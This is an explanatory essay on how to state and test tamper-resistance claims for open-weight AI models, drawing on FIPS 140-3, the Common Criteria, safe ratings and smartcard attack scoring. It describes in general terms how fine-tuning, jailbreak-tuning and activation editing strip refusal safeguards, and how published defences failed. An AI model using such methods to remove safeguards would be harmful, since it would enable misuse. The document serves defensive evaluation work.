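# Graded tamper-resistance claims for open-weight AI models: how to specify and test them

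## What it means for an open-weight model to resist tampering

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, developers usually train it to withhold help with things like weapons, fraud or hacking. A safeguard is a protective property like this, built into the model's parameters. It is tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove. Researchers now claim tamper resistance for a growing number of training methods.

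The claim matters because nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

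Makers of smartcards and cryptographic modules face a similar problem, and for decades they have graded resistance under schemes such as FIPS 140-3 and the Common Criteria. Open-weight models are far from having such grades. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no standard approach even to evaluating tamper resistance.

### Weights, activations and how people change them

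A language model processes text through a long series of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same until somebody alters them. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with every prompt.

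Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. At each step, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction BA that is added to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. This makes fine-tuning practical on modest hardware.

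Activation editing changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without training the model. For instance, it can suppress a pattern of activation that accompanies refusals. An equivalent edit to the weights can make some of these changes permanent.

Much of the protection on closed models comes from filters outside the model that screen requests and answers. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, since anyone can run the model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about access rules. Licences also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A claim of tamper resistance can therefore rest only on the weights themselves.

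### Refusal safeguards and ignorance safeguards

A refusal safeguard trains a model to decline requests it is able to fulfil. For example, a chat model that can write bank letters is trained to decline when someone asks for an email that impersonates a bank and requests a password. An ignorance safeguard leaves the model without the knowledge it would need to help. If its training data contained almost nothing about dangerous viruses, the model may try to answer a specialist question about them, but it can only guess.

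In the best-known example of the second kind, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from a training set and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions where they could not compare the answer options, with no apparent loss of unrelated ability.

A refusal safeguard leaves the harmful ability intact, so an attacker only has to disrupt the model's tendency to refuse. With an ignorance safeguard, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the models' hazardous knowledge did not improve. The same harmless training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how an already trained model processes harmful material. But the filtered models answered well when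 the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an ignorance safeguard offers little protection if the model can look up what it lacks.

Keeping a model ignorant can't prevent every kind of harm either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. Filtering would not work for the bank email, because removing the ability to write it would also remove the ability to write letters.

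Testing a model before any tampering will not always show which kind of safeguard it has. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, can look very successful in such a test. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight of these methods to a Llama 3 model from Meta. The original model scored 70 percent on a four-option biology test that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The method with the best balance of forgetting and usefulness lowered the score to 26 percent, roughly chance, but the most effective tampering attack raised it back to 66 percent. Across the methods that left the model usable, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning recovered most of the knowledge that had seemed lost, which shows that it had still been in the model.

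### Tampering by accident and on purpose

Che and colleagues define model tampering attacks as adversarial modifications to a model's weights or latent activations, unlike attacks that only search for an effective prompt. Hossain and colleagues also define tampering as changes to weights or activations, but they don't require an adversary, so their definition includes changes that weaken a safeguard by accident.

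Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safeguards by accident. For example, a firm may fine-tune a chat model on its own harmless documents and end up with a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues say that standard evaluations often miss this change. Deliberate removal is a different problem because an attacker can choose the data, try many configurations and keep the most harmful result.

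A defence can reduce the harm that fine-tuning causes by accident without reducing the harm from deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates answers from 0 to 1 by how much they help with a harmful request. An undefended Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A version with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, a modest improvement, but still averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering.

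Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make the same distinction between a "safety regime", without adversaries, and a "security regime", with motivated ones. Their method, SpecDef, rescales parts of the weights so that ordinary training breaks down while the model's answers stay the same. They prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger. SpecDef may well be worth having against accidents, but a developer who advertised it simply as "tamper-resistant" would mislead people.

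### What "thousands of fine-tuning steps" leaves out

Casper and colleagues note that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams have confirmed only several hundred. Much of the problem is that a claim like "this model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps" specifies very little.

Saying that a model resists tampering does not identify the attack. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 models, searching over configurations for each pairing of attack and model. For 14 of the models, the most damaging kind was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to give way to a particular style of prompt. Perturbing the activations did comparatively little to the larger models in the main set. A developer who had tested one of those larger models only by perturbing its activations could have truthfully reported a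 good result.

The attack's training data matter as much. In the same study, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and only 2 percent of its data was harmful. Every configuration of the defence had a harm score of 0.82 or higher after the full-strength attack.

Tamper resistance also depends on the settings of the training run, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR and described it as the first to be "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". Rosati and colleagues later attacked a TAR model at five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60 percent on a test of hazardous biology. At the lowest rate, it was still at about 31 percent when the run ended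 after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60 percent after an average of 66 to 126 steps. The same model could therefore be accurately described as resisting 500 steps or as failing within 130, depending on the learning rate.

Whether a model "resists fine-tuning" also depends on what counts as a successful attack, which the phrase doesn't specify. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model carrying a defence called Vaccine, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.013 to 0.393. The defence failed if the harm threshold is 0.3 but held if it is 0.5.

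An attack that removes a model's safeguards can also damage its capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues searched for attacks that maximised harm, with no other condition, one Qwen model fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It complied with harmful requests but would have been poor at helping to carry them out. They therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its original score. A developer can also make a model resistant by damaging its capabilities before release. The TAR model they tested scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

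The number of training steps is an imprecise measure of tampering. A step is one update of the weights, and the amount of text used in each step depends on the batch size, so two claims of "1,000 steps" may describe quite different amounts of work. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as alternative measures.

### Claims that a test could refute

These gaps make the sentence hard to refute. If an outside team breaks the model in 70 steps, the developer can reply that the team used different data, a harsher learning rate, or too low a bar for harm. Each reply may be fair, because the sentence did not specify any of these conditions.

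A falsifiable claim states in advance a test that someone could carry out and a result that would show the claim to be false. A developer who names an attack but no threshold can always call the outcome a partial success. People other than the developer must also be able to run the test. If it needs a dataset that only the developer holds, or more computing time than any evaluator can pay for, outsiders cannot refute the claim in practice.

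Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Che and colleagues observe, the worst behaviour that evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. One successful attack within the stated limits refutes the claim, whereas a hundred failed attacks give it only some support, provided the people running them were capable and tried hard.

### Why resistance is a matter of cost

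The simplest falsifiable claim would be that no amount of fine-tuning removes the safeguard. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls this strong resistance and sets it against a weaker kind. Write f(t) for the model's harm score after t steps of harmful training, and φ for the highest score the defender accepts. Then:

- strong resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however large
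- weak resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t up to some budget T

With weak resistance the safeguard does eventually give way. The defender's aim is to make T larger than the attacker can afford.

Nobody has shown strong resistance for a language model, and there is good reason to think nobody will. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make this more laborious. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defender is in a weak position because it commits once, before release, and the attacker then looks at the released weights and picks a budget. They tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, with each attack running for 3,375 steps, or three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520.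 One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but that model was also markedly less capable from the start, and the researchers do not know whether the defence would survive a longer attack. Newer work has not changed this conclusion much. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its own defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

Claims about the cost of tampering also have an upper limit, because attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch don't need to defeat a safeguard. Like most work in this area, Rosati and colleagues' paper excludes such attackers.

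Below that ceiling, computing time is probably not the main obstacle to tampering. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 10,000 steps in their tests, acknowledge that this "is not a very large amount" because someone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting data. The biology dataset they used in their attacks belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. How much harder, and how good the data would need to be, is not well understood.

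Only one person may need to spend the resources to remove a safeguard, because that person can then upload the modified model for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone can download one of these with almost no effort. A claim about the resources an attack requires must therefore specify whether it means the first successful attack or a repeat of it.

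## How FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria define security levels

Two standards dominate the grading of security hardware, and their levels measure different things. FIPS 140-3, which the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic products, mostly lists protective features a product must have. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, has one scale for how deeply evaluators examine a product and another for how strong an attacker it withstands. Anyone who wants to grade open-weight models could borrow from either standard.

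### FIPS 140-3: levels as lists of features

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption and holds the keys, such as a chip, a sealed box in a data centre or a software library. FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four security levels across eleven areas, such as authentication, self-tests and physical security. A module gets a rating in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these ratings.

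The working group that developed the first version of FIPS 140, published in 1994, wanted its security levels to cover data ranging from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives, and modules kept anywhere from a guarded facility to a place with no protection at all. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is only a few pages long and takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012.

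Physical security best shows how the levels build on each other. AMD's guide to the standard, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), describes them. Level 1 requires only production-grade components with the usual protective coating, which does not stop someone from opening the device with a screwdriver.

Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals, coatings or casings that show damage when someone interferes with them. The module must also be opaque enough to hide its inner workings. Tamper evidence does not prevent an attack, and it helps only if someone later inspects the module and acts on what they find.

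Level 3 adds tamper detection and response. The module needs a strong enclosure, and if someone tampers with a removable cover or door, the module must immediately erase its unprotected secrets, such as encryption keys (zeroisation). Any openings must resist direct probing, and tamper-evident seals must be individually identifiable, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace a broken seal.

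An attacker might try to make the module malfunction by heating it, cooling it or changing its voltage, without breaching the enclosure. At level 3, the manufacturer can address this by building in sensors that shut the module down or erase its secrets when conditions leave the normal range. Alternatively, it can have a laboratory push the module outside that range and confirm that it keeps working normally, shuts down or erases its secrets.

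Level 4 requires the sensors, and detection and response must cover the entire enclosure. The module must also be protected against fault induction, in which an attacker causes errors, for instance by briefly changing the voltage, to make the module reveal a secret or skip a check.

### What a FIPS laboratory tests

*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's changes to the international test procedures. For the hard enclosures at levels 3 and 4, the manufacturer must describe the strength or hardness of the material and explain why it suits the design. The tester then checks the hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures of the module's intended range. To test erasure, the tester triggers the erase command and then tries to use each unprotected secret that was in the module. Erasure must also be fast enough that an attacker cannot extract anything during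 it.

The laboratory has to describe its methods and results, not just answer yes or no. If the manufacturer's reasoning about erasure is unclear, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer.

These tests can refute a claim, since a module fails if a key survives erasure. But the claim is that the module has a feature, not that it resists attack for a given time. Schaffer's hardness test sets no minimum time for which the enclosure must withstand a drill, and a buyer cannot tell from "level 3" whether breaking in would take an afternoon or a year. According to NIST, the main goal of a security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and the same idea of resistance applies to open-weight models. But the four levels put no figure on that cost, and NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

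A FIPS level can also cover less than a buyer might assume. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page that the agency still updates, lists an active level 1 certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs written in Go. The entries for physical security and non-invasive security are both "N/A". (Non-invasive attacks measure things like a device's power use without opening it.) The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside.

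Like the Go library, model weights have no casing to seal. Detection and response would not transfer easily either. Erasing a key works because the attacker has only one device, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep an untouched copy and start again whenever tampering ruins the model.

### The status of older FIPS certificates

Many products still carry certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, which dates from 2001. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September 2026 as the date these certificates moved to "Historical" status. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the validation programme still supports buying and using these modules for existing systems. FIPS 140-3 itself is stricter and warns agencies not to base procurement decisions on the historical list. The modules have not physically changed, but buyers can no longer treat their certificates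 as current.

ISO/IEC has withdrawn the 2012 edition of the international standard that FIPS 140-3 uses. In February 2025 it published a replacement, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), which also has four levels and eleven areas. Schaffer's test requirements, however, specify the 2012 edition. "Level 3" is therefore incomplete without the name and edition of the standard, and a grade for an open-weight model would need a version number for the same reason.

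### The security target

A Common Criteria evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the developer states what the product should protect and against which threats. It identifies the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration under test. It lists assumptions about the environment, for example that administrators are trustworthy or that the device stays in a locked room. It also specifies the security functions that should counter the threats and how thoroughly the laboratory will check them.

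For common types of product, governments and industry groups publish templates called protection profiles. Without one, developers have a lot of freedom in what they claim. The laboratory checks that the security target is complete and consistent before it evaluates the product, but it doesn't usually decide whether the listed threats are the ones a particular buyer should worry about.

A certificate means little without its security target. If the security target for a network device assumes that attackers have no physical access, the laboratory can correctly pass the device even if anyone with a soldering iron could read its keys. Similarly, a claim for an open-weight model might cover fine-tuning but exclude activation editing. Such a claim could be honest and useful if the exclusion appears next to the grade.

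### Assurance levels and attacker levels

The best-known Common Criteria ratings are the evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. They describe how much evidence the developer provides and how rigorously the laboratory examines it. At EAL1 the evaluators work mainly from a description of the product's interfaces, its user guidance and their own tests. By EAL4 they also see the detailed design and at least part of the source code or its hardware equivalent. EAL7 requires formal methods, in which the developer describes parts of the design mathematically and proves properties of them. The levels also cover the developer's procedures, such as version control, secure delivery and the security of the development site.

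A separate scale, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, covers vulnerability analysis. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for weaknesses that might affect the product, then test whether they can exploit them. From AVA_VAN.2 they also examine the design documents for weaknesses, and from AVA_VAN.3 they examine the source code as well. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a more methodical search.

Each AVA_VAN level sets the attack potential that a product must withstand. Attack potential is a score for the total effort an attack needs, including time, expertise and equipment. The scale runs from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. A product can pass even if the evaluators know how to break it, as long as the attack needs more effort than the level covers. The Common Criteria term for such a weakness is "residual vulnerability".

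Each assurance level includes a minimum level of vulnerability analysis:

| Assurance level | Official description | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
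| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

### Why high assurance does not mean high resistance

The EAL and the attacker's level generally rise together, but a higher EAL can mean more scrutiny against the same level of attacker. Moving from EAL1 to EAL3 requires a much closer examination, while the attacker stays at Basic. The same is true from EAL6 to EAL7, where the attacker is already at the top of the scale. In both cases, the extra work gives a buyer better grounds for believing the same claim.

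Developers can also raise one scale without the other. The Common Criteria allow them to "augment" an assurance level with a component from a higher one, which certificates often mark with a plus sign. For example, the standard protection profile for smartcard chips requires EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5. A chip that meets it has withstood attackers with High attack potential, whereas a product with a plain EAL5 certificate has withstood only those with Moderate potential. Comparing only the EAL numbers would therefore rank the less resistant product higher. The plus sign alone is little help, because a developer can also earn it for something unrelated to attacks, such as a good procedure for fixing reported flaws.

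The security target can weaken the link further. In 2002, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate, augmented with flaw remediation. The evaluation followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aimed to protect against inadvertent or casual attempts to break the system's security. That assumption may have been reasonable for some offices, but it did not fit the internet, and the certificate gave no assurance that the system could withstand determined attackers there.

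However, a developer can't claim AVA_VAN.5 after a superficial evaluation, because the higher vulnerability analysis levels require the laboratory to have the design and the source code. A claim of high resistance therefore needs extensive evidence, but an evaluation with extensive evidence can still find that resistance is low. This seems right for open-weight models too. A laboratory given a developer's training data, code and logs could establish with high assurance that a model is easy to tamper with, because ten steps of fine-tuning would remove its refusal safeguard.

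The European Union's certification scheme for IT products, EUCC, emphasizes the attacker a product must resist. It issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on the product's vulnerability analysis. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 count as substantial, and AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 count as high. These are still officially called assurance levels, which probably doesn't help buyers distinguish assurance from resistance to attack.

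### Developer, laboratory and certification body

Common Criteria evaluations involve three parties. The developer writes the security target, supplies the product and its documentation, and usually pays for the evaluation. An independent laboratory examines the product, tries to break it and writes a technical report. A certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's BSI, oversees the laboratory, reviews its report and decides whether to issue a certificate. Because the certification body sees reports from several laboratories, it can notice when one laboratory is more lenient than the others.

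Under FIPS 140-3, too, vendors take their modules to accredited laboratories, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews every submission. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules.

Research on tamper-resistant models mostly has only the first of these parties. The people who invent a defence also choose the attacks, run them and report the result. Other researchers may test the defence later, as happened with TAR, but nobody is responsible for ensuring that they do, and no equivalent of the certification body decides whether the original claim should stand.

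### Schemes that fix the effort in advance

Some schemes fix an amount of effort directly. PSA Certified, which evaluates chips for connected devices such as smart meters and cameras, fixes how much effort the laboratory spends. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) describes the scheme as a "fixed time" evaluation of the chip's root of trust, the component that provides trusted security functions to the rest of the device. Level 1 uses a questionnaire. At levels 2 to 4, an approved laboratory tests the chip against a published catalogue of attacks, and an independent certification body must approve the result.

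The catalogue includes reading a chip's memory, exploiting a debugging connection the manufacturer left open, and disturbing the chip while it starts up. GlobalPlatform also lists the factors for rating an attack: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. The laboratory therefore has a limit on its own time and a way to judge how much effort any attack it finds would take.

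A fixed testing time makes the cost of an evaluation predictable and stops one laboratory from quietly doing much less work than another. But an attacker can take longer than the tester. If a laboratory has 30 days and the only practical attack takes 40 days to develop, the product could pass and a criminal could break it ten days later. Once the attack exists, repeating it might take an hour. A pass supports the claim that competent people found no successful attack in the time they had, which is weaker than the claim that breaking the product takes that long.

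The same gap would exist for models. An evaluator with a week of computing time can try only a limited number of fine-tuning configurations, and might miss one that works in ten minutes. A fixed budget is still a sensible way to organise testing, but the published result should report the time spent searching separately from the time each attack takes to run.

Burglary ratings for safes come closer to measuring the attack itself. UL 687, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, names each class after the tools that the testers may use and the number of minutes the safe must hold out:

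- TL-15 covers 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills, portable electric tools and devices that apply pressure.
- TL-30 covers 30 minutes and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws.
- TRTL-30 also covers 30 minutes and adds cutting torches.
- TXTL-60 covers 60 minutes and adds explosives.

The minutes include only the time testers spend working on the safe, not the time they spend resting or changing tools, so a real burglary would take longer than the rating. The testers also study the safe's construction beforehand, so the rating does not depend on burglars being ignorant of the design. Testers of open-weight models also need to assume that attackers know the design, because attackers can inspect every weight.

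UL 687 also defines success. Testers defeat a TL-15 safe if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. A team can therefore refute the claim that a safe is TL-15 by doing either within 15 minutes with the permitted tools. The claim that a model "resists thousands of fine-tuning steps" doesn't specify which attack methods are allowed or what counts as success.

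Even so, buyers can overlook that a plain TL-15 or TL-30 rating covers only attacks on the door and front face. For the other sides of a TL-15 safe, the standard specifies a minimum thickness of steel or equivalent protection, which is a feature requirement like those in FIPS 140-3. Buyers who worry about attacks from the side or back need a class ending in "x6", which extends the timed test to all six sides. Similarly, a model could resist fine-tuning but not activation editing, so a rating based only on fine-tuning attacks would not cover both.

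Net working time is a simpler measure than attack potential, and it works partly because safes are physical. A burglar must drill each safe separately, with heavy, noisy tools. Once someone uploads a tampered copy of a model, others can use it without repeating the work, so a rating in minutes or training steps would describe only the first attack.

### Features, effort and evidence

A security level can thus refer to a product's features, the attack effort it has withstood, or the evidence that somebody has examined. A developer who claims "level 3 tamper resistance" for an open-weight model could mean that the model has a particular safeguard, such as training on filtered data. The developer could also mean that the model survived a specified set of attacks within a stated budget, or that an outside laboratory inspected the training process.

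A level that only requires a feature to be present is the easiest to check, and it makes sense where engineers already know that the feature works, as they do with hard enclosures after long experience of drilling into them. Nobody has comparable experience with safeguards in model weights. TAR, one such safeguard, failed quickly at most of the learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried. It could still have earned a grade for having the defence, but not one that required it to withstand 500 steps at every learning rate they tried.

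The grade should therefore probably measure effort. Evidence needs a separate rating, as in the Common Criteria, because a result deserves more trust if it comes from an independent laboratory with full access to the model's training records than if it comes from the developer. Combining the two into a single number would let a developer offset a weak safeguard with good documentation.

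## How smartcard evaluators score the effort of an attack

Smartcard laboratories calculate attack potential by awarding points for what each successful attack requires. Smartcard chips go into bank cards, passports and similar products, so attackers can get copies and work on them in private.

The EU certification scheme, EUCC, takes its point values from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Version 2 was a draft when it appeared in February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for certifications begun on or after 29 December 2025. Evaluations already under way on that date can continue under the earlier version.

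The Common Criteria also have a general points table for other kinds of product. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, compares it with the smartcard table. Elapsed time can add up to 19 points in the general table, but in the smartcard table it can add at most 6 for finding an attack and 10 for repeating it. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which table was used.

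### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators score a complete attack path, which starts with a card as sold and ends with a stolen key or some other useful result. They divide the effort into two phases.

Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product, including building any special equipment. ENISA assumes this work produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes a different attacker does this using the script.

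In an attack that uses a laser to make a chip miscalculate, the first attacker may spend weeks finding the right spot on the chip and the right moment to fire. The script records both, so the second attacker can skip the search and may also need less skill. Evaluators often estimate the effort of exploitation without repeating the whole attack, but they have to document their reasons.

When an experiment reveals only part of a key, evaluators must work out how an attacker would complete the attack, perhaps by trying every possibility for the rest of the key, and count that effort too.

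Unlike the general Common Criteria method, smartcard evaluation separates the two phases, because the banks and governments that rely on certificates need to know what happens after someone publishes an attack script online. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020), a review of attacks that force hardware errors, explains that a very high initial cost will deter attackers with small budgets, while a high cost of repetition prevents an attack from scaling.

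Evaluators score the two phases separately and then add the scores, because a complete attack includes both. They assume that the first attacker shares everything with the second. ENISA calls this the worst case and concedes that it is not always true, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves.

If every card of a certain type contains the same master key, an attacker who extracts it from one card can include it in the script, and nobody needs to attack a second card. Exploitation then earns no points, however hard it would be to extract the key again.

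### The six factors

ENISA's table awards points for six factors. In each pair below, the first number is for identification and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient attacker 2/2; single expert 5/4; multiple expert 7/6 |
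| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Access to samples | under 10 samples 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

**Elapsed time** is the time the attack would take, which may differ from the time the evaluators spent on it.

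The **expertise** rating depends mainly on whether the attacker has to invent anything. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise a new attack, or adapt a complex one to a new target. "Multiple expert" applies only when the attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and physically altering chips. Laboratories develop their own procedures, so ENISA tells them to rate the difficulty for an outsider who lacks those procedures.

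**Knowledge of the product** covers information the attacker needs about the design. Restricted information is available outside the company under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive and critical information stays with progressively smaller groups of staff, under tighter protection. A "critical+" level, worth 9 points in identification, covers information that only a few individuals have. The evaluators usually see the whole design, but the information does not count as public in the scoring because of this. Exploitation rarely earns points here because the script normally contains whatever the second attacker needs to know.

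**Access to samples** is scored mostly by the number of chips an attack needs. An attack may need many because it works only some of the time, tends to destroy the chip, or requires combining measurements from several copies. If the developer counts the chip's packaging as part of its protection, difficult packaging can add a few points.

**Equipment** depends mainly on the purchase price:

- up to €10,000: standard
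- between €10,000 and €200,000: specialised
- over €200,000: bespoke

These prices are for each machine, new or refurbished, not for the whole attack. A personal computer and a high-end graphics card count as standard equipment, a high-end laser workstation as specialised, and the most advanced electron microscopes as bespoke. ENISA allows exceptions, for instance when an attacker could rent an expensive machine, and expects to revise the bands as prices change.

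The total then gives the rating:

| Total points | The product resists attackers with this attack potential |
|---|---|
| 31 or more | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 0–15 | No rating |

### Open samples and sibling products

Evaluators have only a few months, so developers sometimes lend them chips that are easier to attack than the ones on sale. An open sample lets evaluators run their own test software and bypass some protections. With a sample with known secrets, evaluators already know the key or can set it themselves. They can then check quickly whether an attack is recovering the right key, and stop once they have recovered enough of it to estimate the remaining work.

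The points for this factor reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to steal an open sample or persuade an insider to supply one. A sample that the developer gives out freely scores 0, while one that never leaves the developer's premises scores 9. These points count only in the identification phase, because ENISA does not allow open samples in the exploitation phase.

Evaluators calculate the score twice. One calculation estimates the effort for an attacker who has no special samples. The other uses the effort the evaluators actually needed, plus the points for the samples. The lower total is normally the final score. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis if they are not.

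Evaluators make an exception for attacks that would be infeasible without the special samples. They discard the calculation that used the samples if the samples are not public and the developer formally states that users cannot access the same function on cards in the field. This prevents a card from failing because of an attack that only the laboratory could carry out.

An attacker may be able to buy a good substitute for an open sample. ENISA uses the term "sibling product" for a product on the market that shares relevant features with the card under evaluation but has fewer protections or more functions. An attacker could practise on the sibling and then move to the real target. When an evaluator uses an open sample, the developer must therefore analyse whether any sibling offers the same feature. If the open sample would earn 5 points as "sensitive" but a sibling is on general sale, the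 points fall to 0, or to 2 if it is not public knowledge that the sibling would work as a substitute.

### When an attack is "not practical"

Some attacks are possible in principle but useless to an attacker, so evaluators can rate a factor "not practical". One such rating makes the whole attack path High, whatever the scores on the other factors.

How long an attack can take and still be practical depends on what the attacker wants. ENISA gives the example of a card used in an online system. If the card contains only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. But if the card contains keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, about how long a generation of cards lasts.

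For samples, ENISA gives formulas. If the developer expects to make n cards, the limits are:

- identification: 2,000 samples or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower
- exploitation: 500 samples or n/(1 + (log n)³), whichever is lower

The logarithm is to base 10, and evaluators round the results down. For a production run of 20,000 cards, they would rate needing 1,025 samples to develop the attack, or 248 to repeat it, as "not practical".

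The same rating applies when an attack needs information that exists only inside highly secured computer systems, or a secret that even the developer cannot learn, such as a key that the chip generates internally and never releases.

This rating affects the total far more than any ordinary number of points. In a sample calculation, Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, writes it as infinity, which makes the total infinite. An evaluator who accepts a weak argument that an attack would take too long could therefore pass a card that should fail.

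### Estimating time beyond the test

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis. In practice, an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. Evaluators therefore need a rule for attacks that would take longer.

The "over four months" row exists for this purpose, and ENISA treats it as an exception. Evaluators can use it only if they have identified an attack path and well-understood measurements show how the time increases. For example, evaluators trying to recover a key by recording a chip's power consumption may succeed with some protections switched off. If they can also measure how much each protection reduces the signal, they may be able to calculate how many recordings the finished card would require. Multiplying that number by the time per recording gives an estimate of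 how long the full attack would take.

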